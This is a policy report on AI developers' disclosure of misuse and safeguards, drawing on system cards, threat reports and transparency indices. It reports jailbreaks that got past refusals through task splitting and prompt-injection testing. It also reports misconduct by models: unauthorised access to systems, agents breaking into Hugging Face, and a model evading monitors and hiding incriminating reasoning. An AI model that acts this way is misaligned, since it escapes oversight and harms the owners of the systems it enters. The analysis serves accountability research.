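# What AI Developers Should Disclose About Misuse, and the Case for Early Accountability and International Norms

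## Misuse, safeguards and who holds the information

Companies that train AI models and sell online access to them can see how people abuse the models, and they largely decide what to tell others about it. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, banned an account that had used Claude to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf for a commercial surveillance platform. Anthropic shared identifying details with partners who track surveillance-for-hire firms, and it disclosed the case publicly that September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

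In this report, a developer is a company or group that trains an AI model and releases it or runs it as a service. Misuse occurs when a person or group uses a model to cause harm or break the developer's rules. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or stop misuse. The debate over disclosure is about how much developers should have to share of what they learn about misuse and safeguards.

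### How abuse prevention works on a hosted model

A hosted model stays on computers that the developer or its business partners control, so every user request passes through systems that can inspect it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the layers of these systems in some detail.

A developer's first safeguard is its rules of use, which are also the most public. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids writing malware, designing weapons and tracking people without their consent, among many other things. It also allows Anthropic to tailor the restrictions by contract for certain government customers, so the published restrictions are not always the ones in force. A developer learns little about real abuse from writing rules, though Anthropic asks outside experts on subjects such as terrorism and child safety to look for gaps in its policy.

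Next, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It tests how well the refusals hold before release and reports results in a system card, the document it publishes with a model. Outsiders can also check this stage by typing in requests, but testing single prompts can miss weaknesses that appear when a harmful task is split up. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian operator, but that the safeguards did less well once the operator cut the work into small pieces and spread them over later sessions.

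During a conversation, separate models called classifiers screen inputs and outputs. Anthropic's classifiers can trigger extra instructions that steer the answer, or they can stop it. The developer starts to learn from this screening what people try to do, while the user learns only that a request failed. Under Anthropic's policy, a block does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much gets past the classifiers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gave one indication in a November 2025 update, which reported that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time in tests.

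Developers monitor whole accounts as well as single exchanges, because some abuse only becomes visible across many conversations. For example, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on a network of dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026, and each conversation read like ordinary role-play. To find such patterns, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries. But it may know which business built a product on Claude without knowing who is using it, because Anthropic tells such businesses that passing on customer identifiers is optional. Outsiders can't see any of this monitoring unless the developer describes it.

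Human reviewers then take the hard cases. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, flagged an account, and reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not contact the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, as O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to the Canadian government. In February 2026 the same person carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people and injured 27, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. OpenAI told the Canadian police what it had seen only after the shooting.

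The last stage, a ban, often stops less misuse than one might expect. Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operators were back within days. Outsiders usually see a ban only as part of a total. On its Transparency Hub, a web page of enforcement figures, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. Anthropic (2026) had reported 1.45 million for the previous six months.

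The almost eightfold rise in bans over half a year may reflect more misuse, better detection, or bulk closures of accounts that resellers had opened. The page does not break the bans down by reason, so a reader cannot tell. Over the same two periods, successful appeals went from 1,700 out of 52,000 (about 3%) to 42,000 out of 398,000 (about 11%), which suggests that Anthropic also banned more people by mistake. The page does not explain that increase either. The child-safety figures are also hard to compare, because Anthropic counted "pieces of content" sent to the US clearing house for such material in one period and "reports" in the next. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) adds some detail because European law requires it, but only for the services that law covers.

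Anthropic publishes more than the law requires, but it discloses less as the information gets closer to real abuse. Its rules are public and its test results partly public, while flags, reviews and reasons for bans mostly stay inside the company. Other developers show a similar pattern. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of developers' openness, found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks, but that the use of their models after release and its effects are among the Index's most opaque areas.

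### What disappears when the weights are public

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Most of the stages above require a developer between the user and the model, and in this case there isn't one.

When a developer releases a model's weights, its rules of use still apply, but it has few ways to enforce them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user who holds the model can trivially switch off any filters shipped with it. Account monitoring, human review and bans are impossible because there are no accounts. The model's trained refusals remain, but they are fragile. Users can fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further on their own examples, and a small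 number of harmful examples can undo its safety training. The developer also cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering, it restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

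A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the consultant's design work with Claude. But the finished platform ran on local models on the service's own machines, and Anthropic said the ban did not affect it.

How much danger this creates is disputed. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and skill to run and modify that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They also concede that one such actor can remove the safeguards and republish the modified model for everyone else, which makes their argument much less reassuring. Attackers may also be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, according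 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

An open-weight developer has little to report about misuse after release, because it cannot see any. It can more usefully disclose, before release, what it removed from the training data and what the model could do once testers had deliberately stripped its safeguards. Data filtering seems to be harder to undo than safeguards added after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which removing biohazard texts made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning that material than post-training safeguards did. A developer can also release a model in steps. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 first, then opened hosted access, and published the weights last.

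Open weights let outside researchers take a model apart and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims, which few outsiders can do with a hosted model. But a company hosting a model can monitor its use, while it is much harder for anyone to see how people use downloaded copies. This makes reports from hosted services more valuable than they look. Tse and colleagues list abuse seen on comparable hosted systems among the few indirect signs of what people do with downloaded models.

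### Three kinds of trouble that rules tend to confuse

Misuse starts with a person who wants something harmful or forbidden. A model weakness is a flaw in a model or its safeguards that lets someone make the model do something the developer meant to prevent. A weakness can exist for months before anyone exploits it, and a researcher with no bad intent may be the first to find it. A model can also take harmful actions unprompted, during a task that nobody meant to be harmful. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

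These categories overlap in practice. A student at a Chinese police academy got Claude to write guidance naming ten private citizens for "control" after it had first refused. This was misuse, and it also exposed a weakness, because further prompting overcame the refusal. But a rule written for one category easily misses another. Usage policies bind users, so they don't cover an act that no user requested. A threat report, in which a developer describes misuse it has caught, need not mention a weakness that only a friendly tester has found. A duty to report harm to a regulator may not apply until harm occurs, and laws define reportable incidents differently. Police can act on a report about a person, but an unprompted act may involve no suspect. Even the careful framework by Tse and colleagues, which covers misuse and accidents, deliberately leaves out loss of control over AI systems because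 of a lack of evidence that open release makes it worse.

### Accountability needs more than publication

The standard analysis distinguishes accountability from transparency, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum with standing to judge it, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists that consequences be possible, even if the forum never punishes anyone, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

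Anthropic's disclosure of the surveillance case from June 2026 is welcome, but it does poorly on this test and is not yet accountability in Bovens's sense. Anthropic explained a good deal, including how the platform sorted people into groups and which firm was probably behind it. But it chose the case and the level of detail itself, it addressed the general public, and no particular body could demand the underlying records or penalize the company if its account was wrong.

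The Tumbler Ridge case comes closer to accountability. Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting and questioned its decision. Two days later, O'Leary promised in writing to strengthen the company's rules for contacting the police and conceded that it would have reported the account under its newer criteria. Bovens would accept this kind of informal obligation, and bad publicity can count as a consequence. But the ministers could not question the decision until they learned of it, which was after eight people had died. Accountability depends on disclosure because a forum cannot judge conduct it does not know about, but disclosure alone is not accountability.

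A forum also needs standards to judge by. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* lists "formulating and applying normative standards" among the tasks of accountability. A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, whether or not a law enforces it. Anthropic writes that it believes it has a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse. That belief would become a norm if other developers came to expect the same of themselves and each other.

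### Who needs to know what

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should begin with the reader and the decision the reader has to make. Both have a stake in the matter, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which drafts disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it. The advice is sound all the same. They write about investors, governments, civil society and AI researchers; for misuse the main audiences, each with a decision to make, are these:

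- Users decide whether to trust a service, and with what.
- Researchers decide which safeguard to test or repair next.
- Other developers decide whether to search their own platforms for the same people and methods.
- Police decide whether to investigate someone.
- Regulators decide whether a developer has met its duties, and what to do if it hasn't.
- The public decides, mostly by voting and complaining, whether the present rules are good enough.

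No single document could serve all of these audiences, and some of what one needs would do harm if another saw it. A report to the police, for example, names a person who may have done nothing wrong. In the dating-app case, Anthropic published the operators' web domains but sent the details of how the apps evaded store review directly to Apple and Google. In its reports on biological research, it withheld the names of institutions, countries and pathogens, partly because it did not claim that the scientists meant any harm.

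The first question to settle is what developers should disclose, to which of these audiences, and in how much detail. The second is whether governments should require disclosure now, while the evidence is patchy and the companies are still changing their methods, or wait until they know better what to ask for. The third is whether national rules can work, since banned users return through servers in other countries and anyone anywhere can copy an open-weight model.

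## What developers publish about safeguards when they release a model

Besides the system card that comes with each model, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety framework, a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Readers need both documents to judge whether a company kept the promises in its framework when it released a model.

### From a capability threshold to a published result

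OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, to meet Californian and European law. The framework covers risks of severe harm, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It sorts these risks into four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control over a model.

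The first step is to set a capability threshold. OpenAI has three tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model offers about as much as public resources do, or some technical help with known methods. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small groups, such as by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved. For biological threats, a Tier 2 model gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did, and a Tier 3 model can help an expert make a new one. The fixed date is sensible because each new model would seem harmless if it were compared only with the previous one.

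OpenAI then runs automated evaluations as a proxy for the real capability, and it decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached the next tier. A low score can help rule the tier out, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it, so OpenAI also looks at other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. It treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. The final decision is a "holistic judgment".

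OpenAI then assesses whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. If it isn't, the company holds the model back until it has added more safeguards. Otherwise, it records why the risk is acceptable and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasoning. It includes the results in a legally required model report and publishes details in a system card.

OpenAI does little to connect test results to safeguards. It describes the tiers at length, but in this document it doesn't tie any particular safeguard to a tier or put a number on "acceptable". An outsider can argue about whether a model belongs in Tier 3, but has little basis for arguing that the safeguards fall short of what Tier 3 requires. OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks is better handled by monitoring after release. That is plausible for influence operations, but it leaves little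 to report at release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, describes the safeguards for one such model. Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That label comes from OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which runs alongside the newer one, but its description is close to Tier 3's. In response, OpenAI strengthened the model's trained refusals, made it more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk, and added monitoring wherever the model uses tools. It also planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first.

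A system card can change after release. OpenAI revised Astra's card on three days in the model's first month, once to correct health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. It logged the changes publicly, which is good practice. OpenAI has a looser duty to revise the report that the law requires. It decides every six months whether its most capable models need an update, and it considers none necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists so many new cards and addenda that this exception could apply often.

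### What a useful statement about a safeguard contains

"We trained the model to refuse dangerous requests" is true of nearly every hosted model and tells a reader almost nothing. A statement worth publishing has five parts:

- the threat that the safeguard addresses, including who the attacker is and what they want;
- who tested it, and with how much effort;
- the share of attacks it stopped, and how many attempts each attacker had;
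- the share of legitimate requests it wrongly blocked;
- the gaps that the developer already knows about.

Two days before Astra's card appeared, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for everyone and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. The two cards make a fair comparison because the models date from about the same time and both companies worry about much the same misuse.

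Anthropic and OpenAI both describe the threat well. Anthropic judged that its model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. OpenAI draws nearly the same line between its second and third tiers. Anthropic acknowledged "some uncertainty" about its judgement and kept the previous model's biological safeguards.

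OpenAI explains its testing method well. It used other AI models to write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Half of the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training, so a good result can't just mean that Astra had memorized the attacks. The comparison with older models is less informative because OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat those models. Astra was therefore bound to look better, as the company points out. The tests also leave out the classifiers and other protections that surround the model in normal use, so they measure only one of the several layers of defence an attacker faces.

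Anthropic reports in its summary that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. How reassuring that is depends on how hard testers searched for one, but the summary doesn't give the number of testers or the hours they spent. The card has a separate section on robustness testing, but many officials and journalists will read only the summary.

A classifier can wrongly block more legitimate requests than there are attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it would stop at most 100 malicious ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 and that its classifiers will block some harmless work. They make fewer such mistakes than the previous model's did at launch, but are more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5,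 another recent model. These comparisons don't show how often the classifiers block harmless work. OpenAI reports that Astra itself refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. But the company also warns that the surrounding safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

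Both companies are franker about known gaps than one might expect in documents released with a product. OpenAI writes that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to, and that it is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. The second admission is important because OpenAI relies partly on that reasoning to detect bad behaviour. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorization more readily than Opus 5.

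One of Anthropic's results also shows how much room there is for judgement in interpreting tests. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are respectable, but a developer that finds fault with its chosen test after its model reaches the range has learned less than it set out to. OpenAI writes in its framework that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, which is a safer approach.

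Readers cannot tell from these two cards which model is harder to misuse, because the companies wrote their own tests and attacked different combinations of model and safeguards.

### Why a block rate needs a number of attempts

Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that it stops two in a row is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. The chance that it stops 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Someone who makes 100 attempts therefore has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. With 69 attempts, the chance is about 50%.

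If a safeguard stops a share *b* of attempts, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − *b*ⁿ.

| Attempts stopped | At least one success in 10 | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers got through about half the time with ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, the same arithmetic would imply a safeguard that stops 93% of them, which sounds rather good on its own.

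OpenAI tested how well Astra resists prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an AI agent that reads it. In Astra's card, OpenAI reports that the defence's average success rate per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That gain of less than four percentage points made failures 18 times rarer. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts would fall from 98% to 19%. With 1,000 attempts at the new rate, it would be 88%.

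Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps pasting in the same failed prompt will do worse. OpenAI avoids assuming independence in another of its tests, which other developers should copy. In this test, an automated attacker holds a conversation with the model and adapts to its answers. For a budget of *n* attempts, OpenAI counts the defence as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of them, and it plots the result against *n*.

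Such a curve still doesn't show how many attempts a real attacker gets, which depends on how soon the developer notices and closes the account and how easily the attacker opens another. The operators who returned to Claude within days of a ban gained more attempts by doing so. A developer that publishes a block rate should therefore also say roughly how many blocked requests lead to a review or a ban.

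### How open developers are overall

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the developers that publish more about their safeguards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Two members of the Index team independently judged whether each company had disclosed enough to earn each point. They agreed in 89% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then contest their scores.

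The average Index score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35. The scores measure openness and are weak evidence about safety. IBM earned many of its points by disclosing facts about training data and computing power that have little to do with misuse.

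Some of the one-year drop in the average score comes from the choice of companies rather than from developers becoming more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, lists four companies scored for the first time: DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and the two at 14. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. Five companies from the 2024 edition were also missing, which makes the two years even harder to compare.

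The team also changed the indicators. It kept only nine as they were, added 55 new ones, and adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Scores can therefore fall even if companies disclose as much as before.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. These reports affect the scores a great deal, because in 2024 companies used them to disclose new information on almost 17 indicators on average. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. Anthropic also stopped submitting one but lost only five points, so missing reports do not fully explain the drop in scores.

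Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, OpenAI by 14 points and Meta by 29. The evidence supports a modest decline in disclosure by several large developers, but not a collapse of 17 points across the industry. The Index is more useful for showing what companies did not disclose in 2025 than for measuring change since 2024. Its home page still listed the 2025 edition as the latest in July 2026, so it does not cover Astra or Fable 5.1.

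Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, earning 15% of the available points on average, followed by how people use the models (25%), computing power (26%) and the effects of release (29%). They scored somewhat higher on safeguards. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Eight listed the safeguards they had added after the main training, and five said which risk each one addressed. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well these safeguards worked, and none released enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

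The Index team suggests some reasons for the pattern. Good capability results help sell a model, while published risks may invite lawsuits. The three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build on a model and so have reason to ask questions. Ordinary chatbot users have much less leverage.

### Ten video models and one reply

Disclosure at release matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot monitor how they are used. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined what the developers of ten popular open-weight video models had reported about preventing sexual deepfakes of real people. The researchers chose general-purpose model families with more than 10,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and searched their technical reports and licences.

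The ten developers published very little about their safeguards. None mentioned a staged release or safeguards added after training to suppress sexual content. Only Cosmos came with a published account of tests for sexual content. Five of the licences prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery. No developer reported testing whether further training on sexual material would defeat its safeguards, although models modified in this way are a major source of the abuse.

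In one sentence of its report on the Wan model, Alibaba stated that it had filtered inappropriate content from the training data. It gave no details and did not reply to the researchers' questions. Wan nevertheless accounted for 40% of the search results for these models in the sexual-content Reddit forums the researchers sampled, compared with 16% in the general ones. The filter may have been weak, or users may have trained the missing material back in, but outsiders cannot tell which from Alibaba's report.

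Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply. The makers of CogVideoX said they had filtered training data and tested for sexual content, but did not say how. Their published report mentioned neither step. Developers may therefore use safeguards that they do not report, so the study cannot show how common these safeguards are. The researchers also read only English-language reports and used sexual content in general as a proxy for content made without consent.

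Some evidence suggests that the missing information would be useful. Stability AI disclosed that it had filtered adult material from the training data of its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0. On Civitai, a platform for sharing modified models, the researchers counted 186 versions of Stable Diffusion 2 tagged for adult content, against 37,075 for the first generation and 19,015 for a later one, SDXL. People made fewer modified versions of Stable Diffusion 2 overall, but adult versions were also a smaller share of them. Differences in design or taste may explain part of this. Outsiders could look for the effect of filtering only because Stability AI had disclosed it.

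### Models at work inside the company

System cards mostly describe what customers get, but developers also use their models internally to write code, run experiments and produce training data, sometimes before any public release. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (April 2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues proposed what companies should report about this use. Their proposal covers any model that does such sensitive work, even if the public can use it too.

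Their list covers four subjects:

- Capabilities: how the internal model relates to public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models it takes up.
- Usage: which tasks it does, how long it works without human direction, and how many changes to the training process an expert reviews.
- Safeguards: how the company monitors the model, and whether anyone has tried to get it past the monitors.
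- Governance: who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

The last subject is most directly relevant to misuse, because employees can abuse a model too and may have access to a stronger one than anyone outside the company.

Charnock and colleagues accept that some of this would help competitors, and that a visible shift of computing power towards internal research could push rivals to speed up. Some detail could also help people evade the safeguards. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted outside evaluators in confidence. That seems workable, since companies already sometimes share such material with evaluators. Their argument about reputation is less convincing. They say that finding worrying uses benefits developers, who can then fix them early. But a company can do this without telling anyone,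 and fear of embarrassment gives it a reason to keep the problem secret.

The case for the proposal grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later wrote that, based on retrospective tests, the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the public was better protected from the models it could use than from the ones OpenAI was testing. Even a thorough account of the safeguards on public products would not have revealed the danger.

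OpenAI has since disclosed more. In the internal deployment section of Astra's card, it describes encrypted copies of the model, monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task, and alignment tests that a model must pass before wide internal use. It also says it paused work that did not comply with the new rules. The section covers much of what Charnock and colleagues ask for on safeguards, but omits how many employees can use Astra and what share of the model's changes to the training process a person reviews.

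## Reports on misuse found after release

If developers disclose how people misuse a model after its release, they do so in threat reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish these reports, and each decides what to include.

### How a case becomes a report

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a network of about 70 fake news sites whose operator used Claude to write and rewrite political stories. In September 2025 the sites ran almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic, which was already investigating influence operations, took the timing as a sign of coordination.

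Its investigators then found that the operator had registered the sites' addresses from France within about ten weeks and ran them all on one setup, which they traced to a single Claude account. They also connected about 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 others that commented on the stories.

Anthropic attributed the network to a French digital advertising agency that changed its politics to suit whoever was paying. Anthropic suspected that one or more of the agency's clients had a stake in the Congolese conflict, but it could not identify them and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

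Anthropic banned the account and the agency and set up detection for the same pattern of behaviour. Its public report listed a sample of the fake sites and the identifier that linked them, and Anthropic offered other companies the full list separately. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles drew little visible response.

Some investigations start with a tip. Anthropic found a small political campaign in Kenya through a lead from OpenAI, and a Russian-run radio propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after hearing from the research group All Eyes on Wagner. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) credits Meta with the lead that exposed a campaign praising Russia in African media.

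Developers usually share reports of misuse privately well before they publish them. For example, Anthropic told governments and other AI companies in May 2026 about the platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and told the public in September. Deciding whether to report an individual user to the police raises separate difficulties.

### What the three companies report

Anthropic's report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which here means training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission. OpenAI's February report covers seven named cases, mostly scams and influence operations. OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two groups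 of accounts that probably originated in China. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) deals mainly with government-backed hackers who used Gemini models in late 2025.

| Company | What it counts | What it withholds | How it judges what AI added | Safeguard failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Selected cases, often with numbers of accounts, messages or targets | Totals for most kinds of misuse; names in the biology cases | Gains in speed, scale and depth | Admits several openly |
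| OpenAI | Named operations, with views and followers for some | The number of accounts in most operations | Mainly by how far the content spread | Mostly describes refusals |
| Google | Named hacking groups and what each used Gemini for | The number of accounts it disabled | Productivity gains as against "breakthrough capabilities" | Leaves them to be inferred |

It is hard to judge how much AI added to an operation. Anthropic calls this addition "uplift" and defines it as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. Measuring it requires estimating what the same people would have done without Claude, and Anthropic usually does this by comparing the work with the staff it would once have needed. The comparison is plausible but imprecise. In one weapons case, a group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find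 out why. This shows that the group relied on Claude, but not what it would have achieved with a textbook and a few more engineers.

Anthropic's assessments are more convincing when it finds little uplift. In one case, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the biological classifiers limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical and explained why by citing what those models can do.

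OpenAI found that a user linked to the Russian network Rybar had generated seven posts from a single prompt, six of which investigators found on different X accounts. One post, on an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, on an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concluded that the size of the audience probably mattered more than the use of AI. That is a sensible reading of six posts, but it concerns only reach, and the user may still have saved many hours of writing.

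For influence operations, OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far content spreads. Category One content stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories reflect wider exposure. OpenAI put a campaign about an alleged cult leader in Argentina at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites had published some of its articles, even though its typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions. The scale is useful for comparing operations, but it does not isolate AI's contribution, because a campaign written entirely by people would get the same score if it spread as far.

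Google can sometimes observe both the preparation and the attack. It saw one group use Gemini to look for particular email addresses and soon afterwards send fraudulent messages to all of them. For the May edition of its tracker, Google also drew on the work of Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins for clients. An AI company without a security business has to guess more about what people did after using its model.

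Google's assessment changed a good deal during 2026. In February, it had not seen government-backed hackers or influence operators achieve breakthrough capabilities with AI. By September, the trade press was reporting its findings under the headline *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026). The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, referring to attackers who use teams of AI agents rather than single prompts. Anthropic reports the same trend. In most of its hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself, though none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The agreement between two companies with separate data is decent evidence of the trend, although both chose which cases to show.

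The companies differ most in how they treat their own failures. Anthropic writes that Claude refused explicit requests from two Iranian security units to profile people, but that its safeguards let through many requests to build software for doing so. In the dating-app fraud, Claude stayed in character even when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, so two research projects on toxins that were not known weapons went ahead largely unimpeded. These admissions are among the most useful parts of Anthropic's report because other developers probably have similar gaps.

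OpenAI puts more weight on what its models refused. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister. The safeguard worked and the model refused, but later that month the user asked it to polish a status report, from which OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. ChatGPT had also helped edit the user's reports on harassing dissidents, which OpenAI treats mainly as a source of insight into Chinese methods. It would have been useful for OpenAI to say whether it thinks the model should have refused that work too.

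Google writes that the hackers' activity triggered Gemini's safety responses, and that it used the cases to train the model to refuse to give such help in future. The need for this training implies that Gemini had not always refused before, but Google doesn't say so directly.

### The surveillance platform in Mali

Anthropic believes that a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, built the surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État, using Claude in place of a team of software engineers. The platform, called Lakana 360, collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three of the country's mobile networks. Officers can enter a phone number and receive a dossier on its owner, written by a language model.

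Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, and Anthropic found that the consultant had designed the platform to get around this requirement. The operator had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes the dossiers, which can keep data indefinitely. The platform can also recognize a voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and match individuals against the national biometric register. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and activists, so a dossier could put the person it describes in serious danger.

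The published report identified the platform and its customer and disclosed the missing legal check. A Malian lawyer, a mobile operator or a foreign government can act on that information. They could not have learned it from Anthropic's half-yearly totals of banned accounts, where this account would only add one to the count.

News of the case spread quickly, but some of the coverage was inaccurate. Digital Journal's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), an AFP story, correctly described a consultant who had used Claude to build the system. But Traoré (2026), in *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l'utilisation de l'IA Claude*, wrote on a Senegalese news site that Malian intelligence was reportedly using Claude to monitor 25 million SIM cards. The difference matters because if Claude had been doing the monitoring, Anthropic could have stopped it by closing the account.

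Claude had only helped write the software. The finished platform runs on local models, so the ban did not affect it, and the service might find another model or consultant to maintain it.

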